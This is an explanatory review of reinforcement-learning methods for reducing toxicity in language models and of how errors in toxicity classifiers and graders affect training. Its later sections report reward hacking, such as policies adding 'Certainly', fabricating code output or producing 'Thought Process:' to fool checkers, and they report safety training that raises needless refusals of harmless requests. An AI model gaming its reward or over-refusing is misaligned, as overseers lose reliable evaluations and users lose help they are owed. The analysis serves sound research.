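*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) replaces PPO with a simpler procedure. The policy generates continuations, Perspective scores them, and the program sorts them into five equal groups from least to most toxic, each with its own special token. The policy then trains on all the texts, including the toxic ones, by next-word prediction with the group's token in front of the prompt. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. This training teaches the policy to associate each token with a level of toxicity, so the program can get clean text by putting the least toxic group's token in front of the prompt. Texts generated this way are added to the pool, and the cycle repeats.

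Quark lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity over 25 continuations from 0.527 to 0.196 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and PPO lowered it to 0.218 with the same reward. The toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.035 with Quark and 0.044 with PPO. Quark also lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.572 to 0.193 on prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas it had not seen in training.

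Perspective again provided both the reward and the evaluation scores, but Lu, Welleck and colleagues also asked people to compare the texts in pairs. On RealToxicityPrompts, the raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, which confirms that toxicity fell. But they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. The result was the same against DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, even though DAPT's average maximum toxicity on Perspective was 0.428.

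The metrics may explain part of this contrast. Average maximum toxicity depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while a rater comparing two ordinary continuations will often find neither toxic. Still, the comparison gives little evidence that people notice a difference between typical texts from Quark and DAPT, even though Quark's score is much lower.

The size of Quark's improvement over GPT-2 is also uncertain. Lu, Welleck and colleagues queried Perspective between January and May 2022 but took GPT-2's scores from a 2021 paper, so retraining of the API may account for part of the drop. A 2025 paper, *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, lists the same 0.196 for Quark and 0.218 for PPO, but 0.385 for GPT-2 Large. With that baseline, Quark's reduction is 49% instead of 63%. The table apparently combines a new score for GPT-2 with old scores for Quark, PPO and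 DAPT. It gives DAPT its old score of 0.428, which would imply that training on non-toxic text made GPT-2 more toxic. The comparison between Quark and PPO avoids this problem because Lu, Welleck and colleagues ran both.

Evidence is stronger when the classifier used to evaluate the model is not the one that supplied the reward. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on scores from their own BERT classifier and evaluated the results with Perspective. To make their classifier less biased against identity terms, they trained it on six tasks at once: detecting toxicity and its subtypes, and recognising which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations a comment mentions.

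Reinforce-Detoxify uses PPO without a value model. As a baseline, it subtracts the reward of the text the policy writes by always picking the most likely token. A text therefore has a positive advantage only if it earns a higher reward than that baseline. The method also adjusts β, the weight of the KL penalty, during training. If the KL divergence rises above a target of 18, β grows by up to 1% per update, and if the divergence falls below the target, β shrinks. A divergence of 18 over 20 tokens is 0.9 per token, which leaves the policy considerable freedom. On average, it can make the tokens it picks about 2.5 times as likely as the original model did.

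Perspective's scores for 20 continuations per prompt fell sharply:

| Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 toxic prompts | 0.642 → 0.174 | 0.700 → 0.040 |
| 2,000 non-toxic prompts | 0.357 → 0.118 | 0.234 → 0.005 |

A quirk of one classifier is a less plausible explanation for these results than for those of Quark or Fine-Grained RLHF. But the BERT classifier was trained on Civil Comments, so the reward and the evaluation share Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and probably some of the same mistakes.

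The BERT classifier also had a gap in its training data. Faal and colleagues labelled comments as toxic if at least half of the raters found them toxic, and as non-toxic if none did. They left out about 396,000 of the 1.8 million comments, which only a minority of raters had found toxic. Mildly offensive text falls into that gap, so the classifier has to extrapolate when it scores such text.

The two papers and Wu and colleagues' study report very different starting scores for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts (0.527, 0.357 and 0.192). They used different model sizes, text lengths, numbers of continuations and versions of Perspective, so comparing their final scores (0.196, 0.118 and 0.081) doesn't show which method works best.

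### Rewriting toxic text with GEM

A reward can also train a model to rewrite toxic text. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, used GRPO for this task and combined two scores in the reward:

reward = λ × non-toxicity of the rewrite + similarity to the original

A BERT classifier estimates the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, and a second model scores how close its meaning is to that of the original text. Without the similarity score, the policy could earn the full reward by producing non-toxic text unrelated to the original.

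Yu and colleagues call the method GEM. It starts with ordinary training on a fifth of ParaDetox, a set of about 11,000 toxic sentences paired with human rewrites, from which they removed pairs whose meanings differed too much. Training then continues with GRPO, using only the toxic sentences. A RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw's data scored the results on 671 test sentences, so this classifier differed from the reward in both model and training data.

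| Rewrites by | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5% | 77.3 | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on all the human rewrites | 86.1% | 83.1 | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GEM | 96.0% | 82.4 | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on all the human rewrites | 90.3% | 83.1 | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GEM | 93.7% | 83.9 | 87.3% |

If the samples are independent, the rise in non-toxic rewrites is about six standard errors for Llama and two for Qwen. Similarity hardly changed, but fluency, which the reward did not include, fell for both models. GEM also produced more non-toxic rewrites than ordinary training on two other datasets. On the harder one, the share rose from 64% to 71% for Llama and 74% for Qwen.

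Yu and colleagues conclude that GEM outperforms human rewriters. The evidence for this is weaker because all the measures are automatic. The similarity measure in particular favours small edits, so a person who completely rephrases a hostile sentence gets a lower score even if the result is better.

In another test, Llama had no example rewrites and refused to answer for 278 of the 671 sentences, and the evaluation counted refusals as failures. GRPO alone raised the share of successful rewrites from 58% to 78%, mainly because refusals fell to 99. Among the sentences the model did rewrite, the share of non-toxic results fell from about 99% to 92%. The similarity score probably caused the drop in refusals, since a refusal is polite but has little in common with the original sentence.

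### Guard models and language-model graders as rewards

By 2026, researchers had largely moved from small toxicity classifiers to guard models and language-model graders, and from PPO to GRPO. The first notebook listed on Hugging Face's *Examples* page for TRL now uses GRPO. The newer rewards mostly measure whether an answer helps someone do harm, which even a polite answer can do.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) compared several such rewards in otherwise similar GRPO runs. The main grader was Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the policy's response meaningfully helps to cause harm. For harmless and borderline prompts, it was one minus the probability that the response is a refusal, because the policy could otherwise earn a perfect reward by refusing everything.

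The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B for 300 steps and ran every set-up twice. At each step, the model generated eight answers to each of 32 prompts. The table shows the results on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Lower values are better on both.

| Reward on harmful prompts | HarmBench: successful attacks | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 0.018 |
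| Jev's probability | 4.0% and 15.3% | 0.009 and 0.013 |
| Jev's answer as yes or no | 16.3% and 16.7% | 0.021 and 0.022 |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0% and 6.3% | 0.046 and 0.031 |
| Yes-or-no verdict of GPT-4o mini | 6.0% and 7.7% | 0.029 and 0.027 |

All the rewards made the model safer on HarmBench, where WildGuard, an open guard model, was one of the best. On StrongREJECT, only Jev's probability made the model safer, and training on WildGuard left the model with a worse score than before.

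The two runs with Jev's probability also differed only in their random seed, but their results on HarmBench were 4.0% and 15.3%. HarmBench has 300 requests, so this difference is nearly five standard errors, far more than chance in the test would explain. A significance test on the outputs of a single trained model, like the one for TRL's models, therefore understates the uncertainty about a reward's effect.

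Reducing Jev's probability to a yes or no removed much of the information in the reward. With yes-or-no rewards, 92% of the groups of eight answers to harmful prompts had identical rewards and so gave no signal. With probabilities, 70–75% did. Chen and colleagues give the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe answers as

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

for groups of eight, where *p* is the probability of a safe answer. If *p* is 0.99, only 7.7% of groups are mixed. A toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would run into the same problem, because current language models rarely write toxic text in response to ordinary prompts.

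Training on Jev's probability made the model less helpful. Its answers to general instructions won only 23% and 34% of the time against the original model's. When Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness score to the reward for harmless prompts, its win rate rose to 59% and 53%, and successful attacks fell to 1.7% and 3.3%. Qwen2.5 7B gained less helpfulness, reaching win rates of 44% and 47%. Jev's fees were about two dollars per run, so a commercial grader is affordable at this scale.

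Chen and colleagues found the opposite problem in models that start out less safe. When they applied GRPO with yes-or-no safety rewards to reasoning models, about half of the groups contained only unsafe answers, so the policy had no safe answers to learn from in those groups. In their main experiments, they used continuous scores from a reward model, ArmoRM, and had Llama Guard 3 grade the answers. The table shows how plain GRPO changed the share of harmful answers on HarmBench and the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

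| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38% → 33% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35% → 28% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 57% → 32% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 52% → 19% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

The Qwen3 models improved only modestly, and the smaller one's share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 8% to 32%. The largest gain came with a sharp rise in unnecessary refusals. Chen and colleagues got much better results by also training the models on examples of safe answers, using separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and applying an extra KL penalty only to the harmless ones. Qwen3 8B's share of harmful answers on HarmBench then fell to 4%, and it refused 1.2% of harmless requests. Ratings by human annotators and GPT-6 confirmed the improvement, so it doesn't depend on one guard model's scores.

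## What do errors in the score do during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to raise its score, including any part of the score that is wrong. The harm depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to produce the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it is equally likely for all texts of the same true quality, and systematic if it depends on the prompt or the wording, such as the presence of a keyword. Systematic errors can change what a policy writes because it can learn which wording causes them, whereas random errors have no such pattern to learn.

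By this definition, a fixed toxicity classifier makes no random errors, because the same text always gets the same score. But many of its errors follow no pattern that a policy could learn, and these seem to act much like random errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach this conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, most of them on mathematics. The difference matters when a policy writes the same text many times, because random errors would average out but the classifier's error stays the same.

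### How random error weakens the learning signal

Suppose a text earns a reward of 1 if the classifier rates it harmless and 0 if it rates it toxic. Let *a* be the reward's false-positive rate, the share of toxic texts that wrongly earn a 1, and *b* its false-negative rate, the share of harmless texts that wrongly earn a 0. (In moderation the terms work the other way round, because a "positive" there is a text flagged as toxic.)

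A harmless text then earns 1 − *b* on average and a toxic text earns *a*. The difference is

(1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*

With a perfect classifier it would be 1. The same factor appears in the advantages. If a share *p* of the policy's texts is toxic, the average reward is (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) + *pa*. Subtracting it from the reward of each kind of text gives

harmless: (1 − *b*) − average = *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

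toxic: *a* − average = −(1 − *p*)(1 − *a* − *b*)

Without errors, these advantages would be *p* and −(1 − *p*), so random error multiplies both by 1 − *a* − *b*. If the classifier passes 10% of toxic texts and rejects 20% of harmless ones, the advantages shrink to 70% of their error-free size, but training still favours harmless text. If *a* + *b* equals 1, both advantages are zero, and if it exceeds 1, training favours toxic text. Statisticians call 1 − *a* − *b* Youden's index, or *J*.

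Si and colleagues' results on chatbot sentences give a rough idea of *J* for real classifiers. Perspective missed 36% of the toxic sentences and flagged about 5% of the harmless ones, so its *J* would be 0.59. The classifier built for chatbot safety rarely flagged harmless sentences but missed 73% of the toxic ones, for a *J* of 0.26. If their errors were random, using either classifier as the reward would still make a policy less toxic, but progress with the safety classifier would be less than half as fast as with Perspective.

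### When noisy rewards slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random error does under GRPO, which also divides the advantages by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, the share *p* of bad outputs changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is a positive constant that sets the step size. Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone decides the direction. If *J* is above 0, bad outputs die out however noisy the reward is, and the noise affects only how long this takes. If *J* is below 0, they take over.

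To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the results at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs, each trained without a KL penalty for two passes through about 10,000 problems.

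| *J* | Wrong programs rewarded (*a*) | Correct programs rejected (*b*) | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As the model predicts, the policy went from improving to getting worse near a *J* of 0. At 0 it barely improved, and slightly below 0 it lost nearly all its ability. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so they do not show whether noise changes the final result.

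At a *J* of 0.3, rewarding wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. This may not carry over to toxicity, because about 87% of the original model's programs were wrong, while a current language model rarely writes toxic text. Under the formula, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs is *J*/σ for very large groups, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. When 87% of outputs are bad, the gap is 0.7 if every error rewards a bad output and 1.6 if every error rejects a good one. When 1% are bad, the same two gaps are 5.5 and 0.7. In a policy that is already mostly harmless, false alarms would therefore slow learning more than missed toxicity, because they cause most of the variation in reward that GRPO divides by.

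In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that moderate noise did little damage in another coding experiment. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and, with a fixed probability, inverted the test results of a whole group of answers at once. The model's average score on 90 other problems was 0.890 without noise and stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%. It fell by two points at 30% noise and by much more at 40%. At 20% noise, the uncertainty is larger than the measured difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points worse than the clean runs to 1.8 points better.

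The interpretation of this result depends on the kind of noise, which here inverts whole groups and turns every advantage *A* in them into −*A*. If a group is inverted with probability *q*, the average advantage is (1 − *q*)*A* − *qA* = (1 − 2*q*)*A*, which is the earlier factor 1 − *a* − *b* with *a* = *b* = *q*. At 20% noise, four groups in five still rank their answers perfectly. A toxicity classifier makes its mistakes text by text, so the same group contains both right and wrong scores.

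Plesner and colleagues also inverted the results of individual answers, which is closer to the errors a toxicity classifier makes. The table shows the best score each model reached with 10% noise.

| Model | No noise | Whole groups inverted | Single answers inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.864 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.866 |

Inverting individual answers lowered performance by almost four points, though these figures come from only one or two runs per model. The claim that 20% noise is nearly harmless therefore holds for a kind of noise that toxicity classifiers rarely produce.

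The effect of reward errors also depends on the policy model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5 7B reached 72% on a mathematics test with 40% of the rewards flipped, compared with 76% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% flipped, although *J* is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

All these experiments used code, mathematics or scientific reasoning, so applying their results to toxicity is an inference. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, while people often disagree about whether a text is toxic. The coding models also had a lot of room to improve, with Qwen3 8B scoring only 0.487 on the Python problems before training.

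### Groups that contain only harmless texts

A policy that rarely writes toxic text mostly produces groups in which every text is harmless. Suppose GRPO draws four such texts with rewards of 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98. Their mean is 0.98 and their standard deviation is 0.0071, so the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. (Software that computes the standard deviation with *n* − 1 gives ±1.22.)

A group with rewards of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 gets the same advantages. GRPO therefore trains the model as strongly to prefer one of two harmless texts whose rewards differ by 0.02 as to prefer a harmless text over a very toxic one. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, would give the harmless texts advantages of only ±0.01.

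A difference of 0.02 is smaller than the typical error of a toxicity score. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and two texts' true scores differ by 0.02, the better text gets the higher reward only 61% of the time. The other 39% of the time, a full-strength update makes the worse text more likely.

Such groups can dominate training. If 1% of a policy's texts are toxic, 92% of groups of eight contain no toxic text. These groups have no effect under a yes-or-no reward without false alarms, but every one of them changes the policy under a continuous score. These changes can be useful. In the GRPO runs with the commercial grader Jev, probabilities gave better results than yes-or-no answers, so small score differences can be informative if the grader is precise enough.

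If the errors have no pattern, their effects largely cancel over many groups, though they waste computation and cause some random drift. But if a certain word always lowers the score by 0.01, it pushes the policy in the same direction in every group where only some texts contain the word. GRPO can turn a tiny but regular error into a large change in wording, even after toxicity has almost disappeared.

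### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied regular errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives (20%) or false negatives (50%) | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
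| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the correct one | Stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Falls almost to zero |

According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with one that wrongly rewarded the word "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that wrongly rewarded "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of its usual, mostly correct calculation. It then earned the full reward whether or not the sum was right, so the reward gave it no further incentive to improve. With "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and made up the output, so it lost its ability to do arithmetic as it learned to use the word.

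The analysis based on *J* does not reveal this danger if the error rates are held fixed. At the start of training, the policy rarely writes the trigger word, so *a* is small and *J* is close to 1. As the policy learns to write the word, more wrong answers earn a reward. Once nearly all of them do, *a* is close to 1 and *J* is close to 0 or negative. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps.

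A low error rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee that training will go well. Egashira and colleagues found a case in which the checker with fewer errors did more harm. Training stalled when the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer, but collapsed when it accepted them on only one side.

A policy doesn't learn to exploit every error, though. The damage depended on how much more reward answers earned with the trigger than without it, and on how often the policy initially wrote the trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not exploit a keyword that earned the false reward only half the time.

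For a toxicity reward, a polite sentence after an insult could act like "Certainly", because it lowers the toxicity score, leaves the insult in place, and is something every language model already writes. An evasive or meaningless answer would be closer to "python", because it replaces the useful text.

A policy also learns to avoid acceptable outputs that the scorer wrongly penalizes. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. A policy trained on a classifier that overreacts to identity terms may similarly learn to stop mentioning the groups those terms refer to.

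Language-model graders have exploitable errors too. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a small language model that predicted the test results, the policy's true score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the reward kept rising. With a larger grader, the true score reached 0.871. Each result comes from a single run. Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case, where 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the grader marked it as correct.

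### Where exploitable errors come from

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trace such errors to the data from which a reward model learns. They name three causes, each of which has a likely counterpart in toxicity data:

- Noise-induced spurious correlation: annotators mislabel a group of texts that share a feature, and the reward model learns to reward the feature. Raters who don't know an antisemitic code word, for example, could mark posts that use it as harmless.
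- Naturally occurring spurious correlation: the labels are right, but an irrelevant feature happens to go with one of them. In Jigsaw's early training data, most comments with certain identity terms were toxic.
- Covariate shift: the policy writes texts unlike any in the training data, where nothing has taught the reward model what to return. Toxicity classifiers learn from complete comments by people, while a policy can produce fragments, endless repetition or strings of unrelated words.

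Pang and colleagues' clearest experiment shows that very few wrong labels can cause this problem. The policy was given the first 36 to 80 digits of a Sudoku grid and had to write the rest. The reward was a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. The classifier was trained on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of all the data) were actually invalid, and these were the only training grids that ended in a 7.

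The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data of the same kind, but it rated all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 in a separate test as valid. Soon after reinforcement learning began, the policy learned to exploit this weakness. The average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, but fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained directly on the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

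If the scores had stayed calibrated, an average reward of 0.85 would have meant that about 85% of the grids were valid. The test accuracy was correct for the grids in the test set, but the policy came to produce a kind of grid that was rare there. A toxicity classifier's AUC on forum comments is limited evidence of how well it would work as a reward, for the same reason.

The experiment shows what can happen, but not how often. Real labelling errors seldom share a marker that is absent from correctly labelled examples, and both models were tiny. Pang and colleagues also chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest reward, which makes the model more likely to exploit errors in the reward.

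However, they found similar behaviour with real data. In a set of translations graded by experts, 98.3% of ellipses ("...") were in passages without errors. A policy trained on a reward model built from these grades put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations, and the translations got worse by a standard measure of quality. In another case, the reward model's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and more than 90% of the policy's summaries shrank to one or two tokens.

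### Reward hacking of toxicity classifiers

There is less direct evidence about toxicity rewards. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2 Large on Perspective's scores with a method similar to Quark, but used written labels such as "nontoxic" instead of special tokens. The paper reports, without giving numbers, that the KL penalty was important for avoiding a policy that had low toxicity but wrote only gibberish. With the penalty, the text was almost as fluent as GPT-2's (perplexity 12.3 compared with 11.3).

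A low toxicity score for gibberish can be correct, because a string of unrelated words is not rude. The reward doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, and it wouldn't even if the toxicity classifier were perfect.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues dropped the penalty in their experiments on summaries and dialogue without such problems. They suggest that the toxicity task needed the penalty because the model had no prior fine-tuning and had to continue a text from only a few words. The rewards probably mattered too, since a grader that scores summary quality gives gibberish a low score.

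A toxicity classifier's mistakes can also inflate the reward directly. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier as the reward reached high scores that a guard model did not confirm.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

A KL penalty works well against gibberish. Under the optimal policy, a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the ratio of two texts' probabilities by at most e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.05, that is about 500 million. But if each token of a meaningless string is a thousand times less likely than an ordinary token, a ten-token string starts out 10^30 times less likely than ordinary text of the same length, so no reward in this range can make it common.

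The effect is different when the exploit uses ordinary language. Suppose a harmless-sounding phrase raises the reward by 0.2 without making the text less toxic. The table shows how often the best policy writes texts with the phrase, depending on β and on how often the original model wrote them.

| β | Phrase in 1% of original texts | Phrase in 0.01% of original texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
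| 0.1 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 69% |

A strong penalty keeps the phrase rare, but it holds back real improvements by the same factor, because it depends only on probabilities and not on whether a gain in reward is real. If a text's reward is 0.2 higher because the text is truly less toxic, its share grows exactly as the table shows. The penalty also pulls the policy towards the original model's faults, including its tendency to produce toxic text.

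Setting a target for the KL divergence leaves the same gap. Reinforce-Detoxify used a target of 18 over a 20-token continuation. At GPT-2 Large's perplexity of 11.3, an ordinary token has a typical probability of 1 in 11.3, so always writing one particular token adds about ln 11.3 = 2.4 to the divergence. A target of 18 would therefore allow a policy to begin every continuation with the same seven ordinary tokens.

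### Extreme errors and the limits of the theory

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a flawed reward as the sum of a text's true value and an error. It shows that whether a KL penalty is enough to make such a reward safe depends on how common extreme errors are.

Suppose the score's error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² on the original model's texts. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million texts. A policy that writes such texts 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the original model. If the policy instead writes texts with errors above 100,000, one in 10,000 is enough to gain the same 10 points, and the divergence falls to 0.001. When errors are this heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the original model and becoming no better.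 Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

A toxicity score between 0 and 1 rules out this worst case, since a text that appears once in 10,000 can add at most 0.0001 to the average reward. A raw logit, as in Hugging Face's experiment, has no such limit. But heavy tails may be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed, meaning that extreme values were very rare. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Writing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by about 0.02.

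Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, the true value of the best policy's texts grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The proof assumes that true value has no upper limit and that errors are independent of it. Toxicity rewards meet neither condition. A text can't be better than completely harmless, and errors often depend on the same features as toxicity. For example, adding bland sentences after an insult raises the reward of a toxic text, but adding them to a text that already scores as harmless changes its reward little.

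A KL penalty also changes the effect of purely random error. Without a penalty, Rad and colleagues' model predicts that noise only delays the disappearance of bad outputs. With a penalty, training settles at a balance between the reward and the penalty, and a weaker signal moves this balance closer to the original model. By the formula for the best policy, the odds of a toxic text are e^(−*J*/β) times the original odds. If the original model writes toxic text 10% of the time and β is 0.2, the final share is 0.07% with a perfect classifier, 0.3% with a *J* of 0.7 and 2.4% with a *J* of 0.3. With a *J* of −0.1, the reward is misleading and toxicity rises to 15%, though the penalty prevents a complete collapse.

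### Tests of over-optimisation

In experiments, the KL penalty limits the damage without removing its cause. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies on imperfect reward models and used a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Kwa and colleagues summarise the results as showing that true quality began to fall once the policy had moved too far from the original model. Pang and colleagues add that a stronger KL penalty slowed this movement, with an effect similar to stopping training earlier, but did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance.

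Pang and colleagues saw the same limit in their work on translation. Their reward model's training data contained almost no highly repetitive translations, and the model scored them about the same as other translations. As the reward rose during training, translations of long sentences became more and more repetitive, and a larger β did not solve the problem. The ellipses also spread despite a KL penalty.

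Choosing β is difficult for a related reason. A weaker penalty lets the policy reach a higher reward, so choosing β by reward alone always leads to the weakest penalty that training can tolerate. Researchers need a second measure, not used in training, to find the point at which a lower toxicity score stops meaning less toxic text.

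## What can a falling toxicity score hide?

A toxicity score can fall because a language model writes less toxic text, or because it avoids harmless text that the classifier mistakes for toxic. Human ratings help tell these apart, and Welbl and colleagues collected them in their study of detoxified language models. They lowered the scores without reinforcement learning, so their results apply to other ways of selecting text by its score.

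### Human ratings after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues compared their original 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a collection of web pages called C4, with versions detoxified by three methods, alone and in combination:

- Training filter: removing documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 left 85%, 57% or 22% of the collection to train on.
- Output filter: the model writes up to four continuations. The program keeps the first one that a BERT classifier scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none does.
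- PPLM: a small classifier reads the model's internal activity during writing and shifts it towards text that the classifier considers harmless.

With the strictest training filter and both other methods, the toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic ones.

The human evaluation covered 300 continuations per setting. High scores are rare after detoxification, so the researchers included extra high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling. The average human rating and the average Perspective score fell together, so the methods did reduce toxicity that people notice.

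But high scores became less reliable after detoxification. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic texts than expected from the scores, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest interventions, most of these texts were false positives. The evidence is weakest for the combination of all three methods, because only three of its texts scored this high.

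The rank correlation between classifier scores and human ratings also changed:

| Setting | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| All three | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Perspective's scores correlated less with human ratings after either filter. The output filter used the BERT classifier, not Perspective, so the drop can't come only from selecting texts by Perspective's own mistakes. PPLM did not lower the correlation, so detoxification doesn't always make Perspective's ranking of texts worse.

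Many of the high-scoring texts mentioned identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model with the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

### Why false alarms come to dominate

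As toxic texts become rarer, a classifier's precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) falls, and a score of 0.7 becomes weaker evidence of toxicity. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 80 toxic texts and 18 harmless ones, for a precision of 82%. If only 10 are toxic, it flags 8 toxic texts and about 20 harmless ones, and precision falls to 29%.

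| Texts that are toxic | Texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 82% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, and the language model has not learned to exploit it.

The same effect could explain most of the rise for the word "gay". If flagged texts containing the word stay as common as before and all other flagged texts become ten times rarer, the word's share of flagged texts rises from 4.1% to 30%. A tenfold drop is plausible because, with longer continuations, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.37 to 0.04. If all prompts were alike, the share of flagged continuations would have fallen elevenfold.

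The table also shows why further training on the score becomes risky. Reducing real toxicity from 1% to 0.1% lowers the flagged share only from 2.8% to 2.1%. A model that already writes little toxic text can therefore lower its measured toxicity more by avoiding harmless texts that the classifier flags than by removing the remaining toxic ones.

### Losses on text about and by marginalised groups

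Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predict text. They used the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* per token, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The strictest training filter raised the loss by 7% on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and by 34% on those it scored at least 0.5. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size.

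Some of this loss is intended, because a model that has rarely seen insults should predict them badly. But the loss also rose unevenly on ordinary text. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), while the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. The original model had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans (3.46 and 3.68), yet filtering harmed predictions about Hispanic Americans most.

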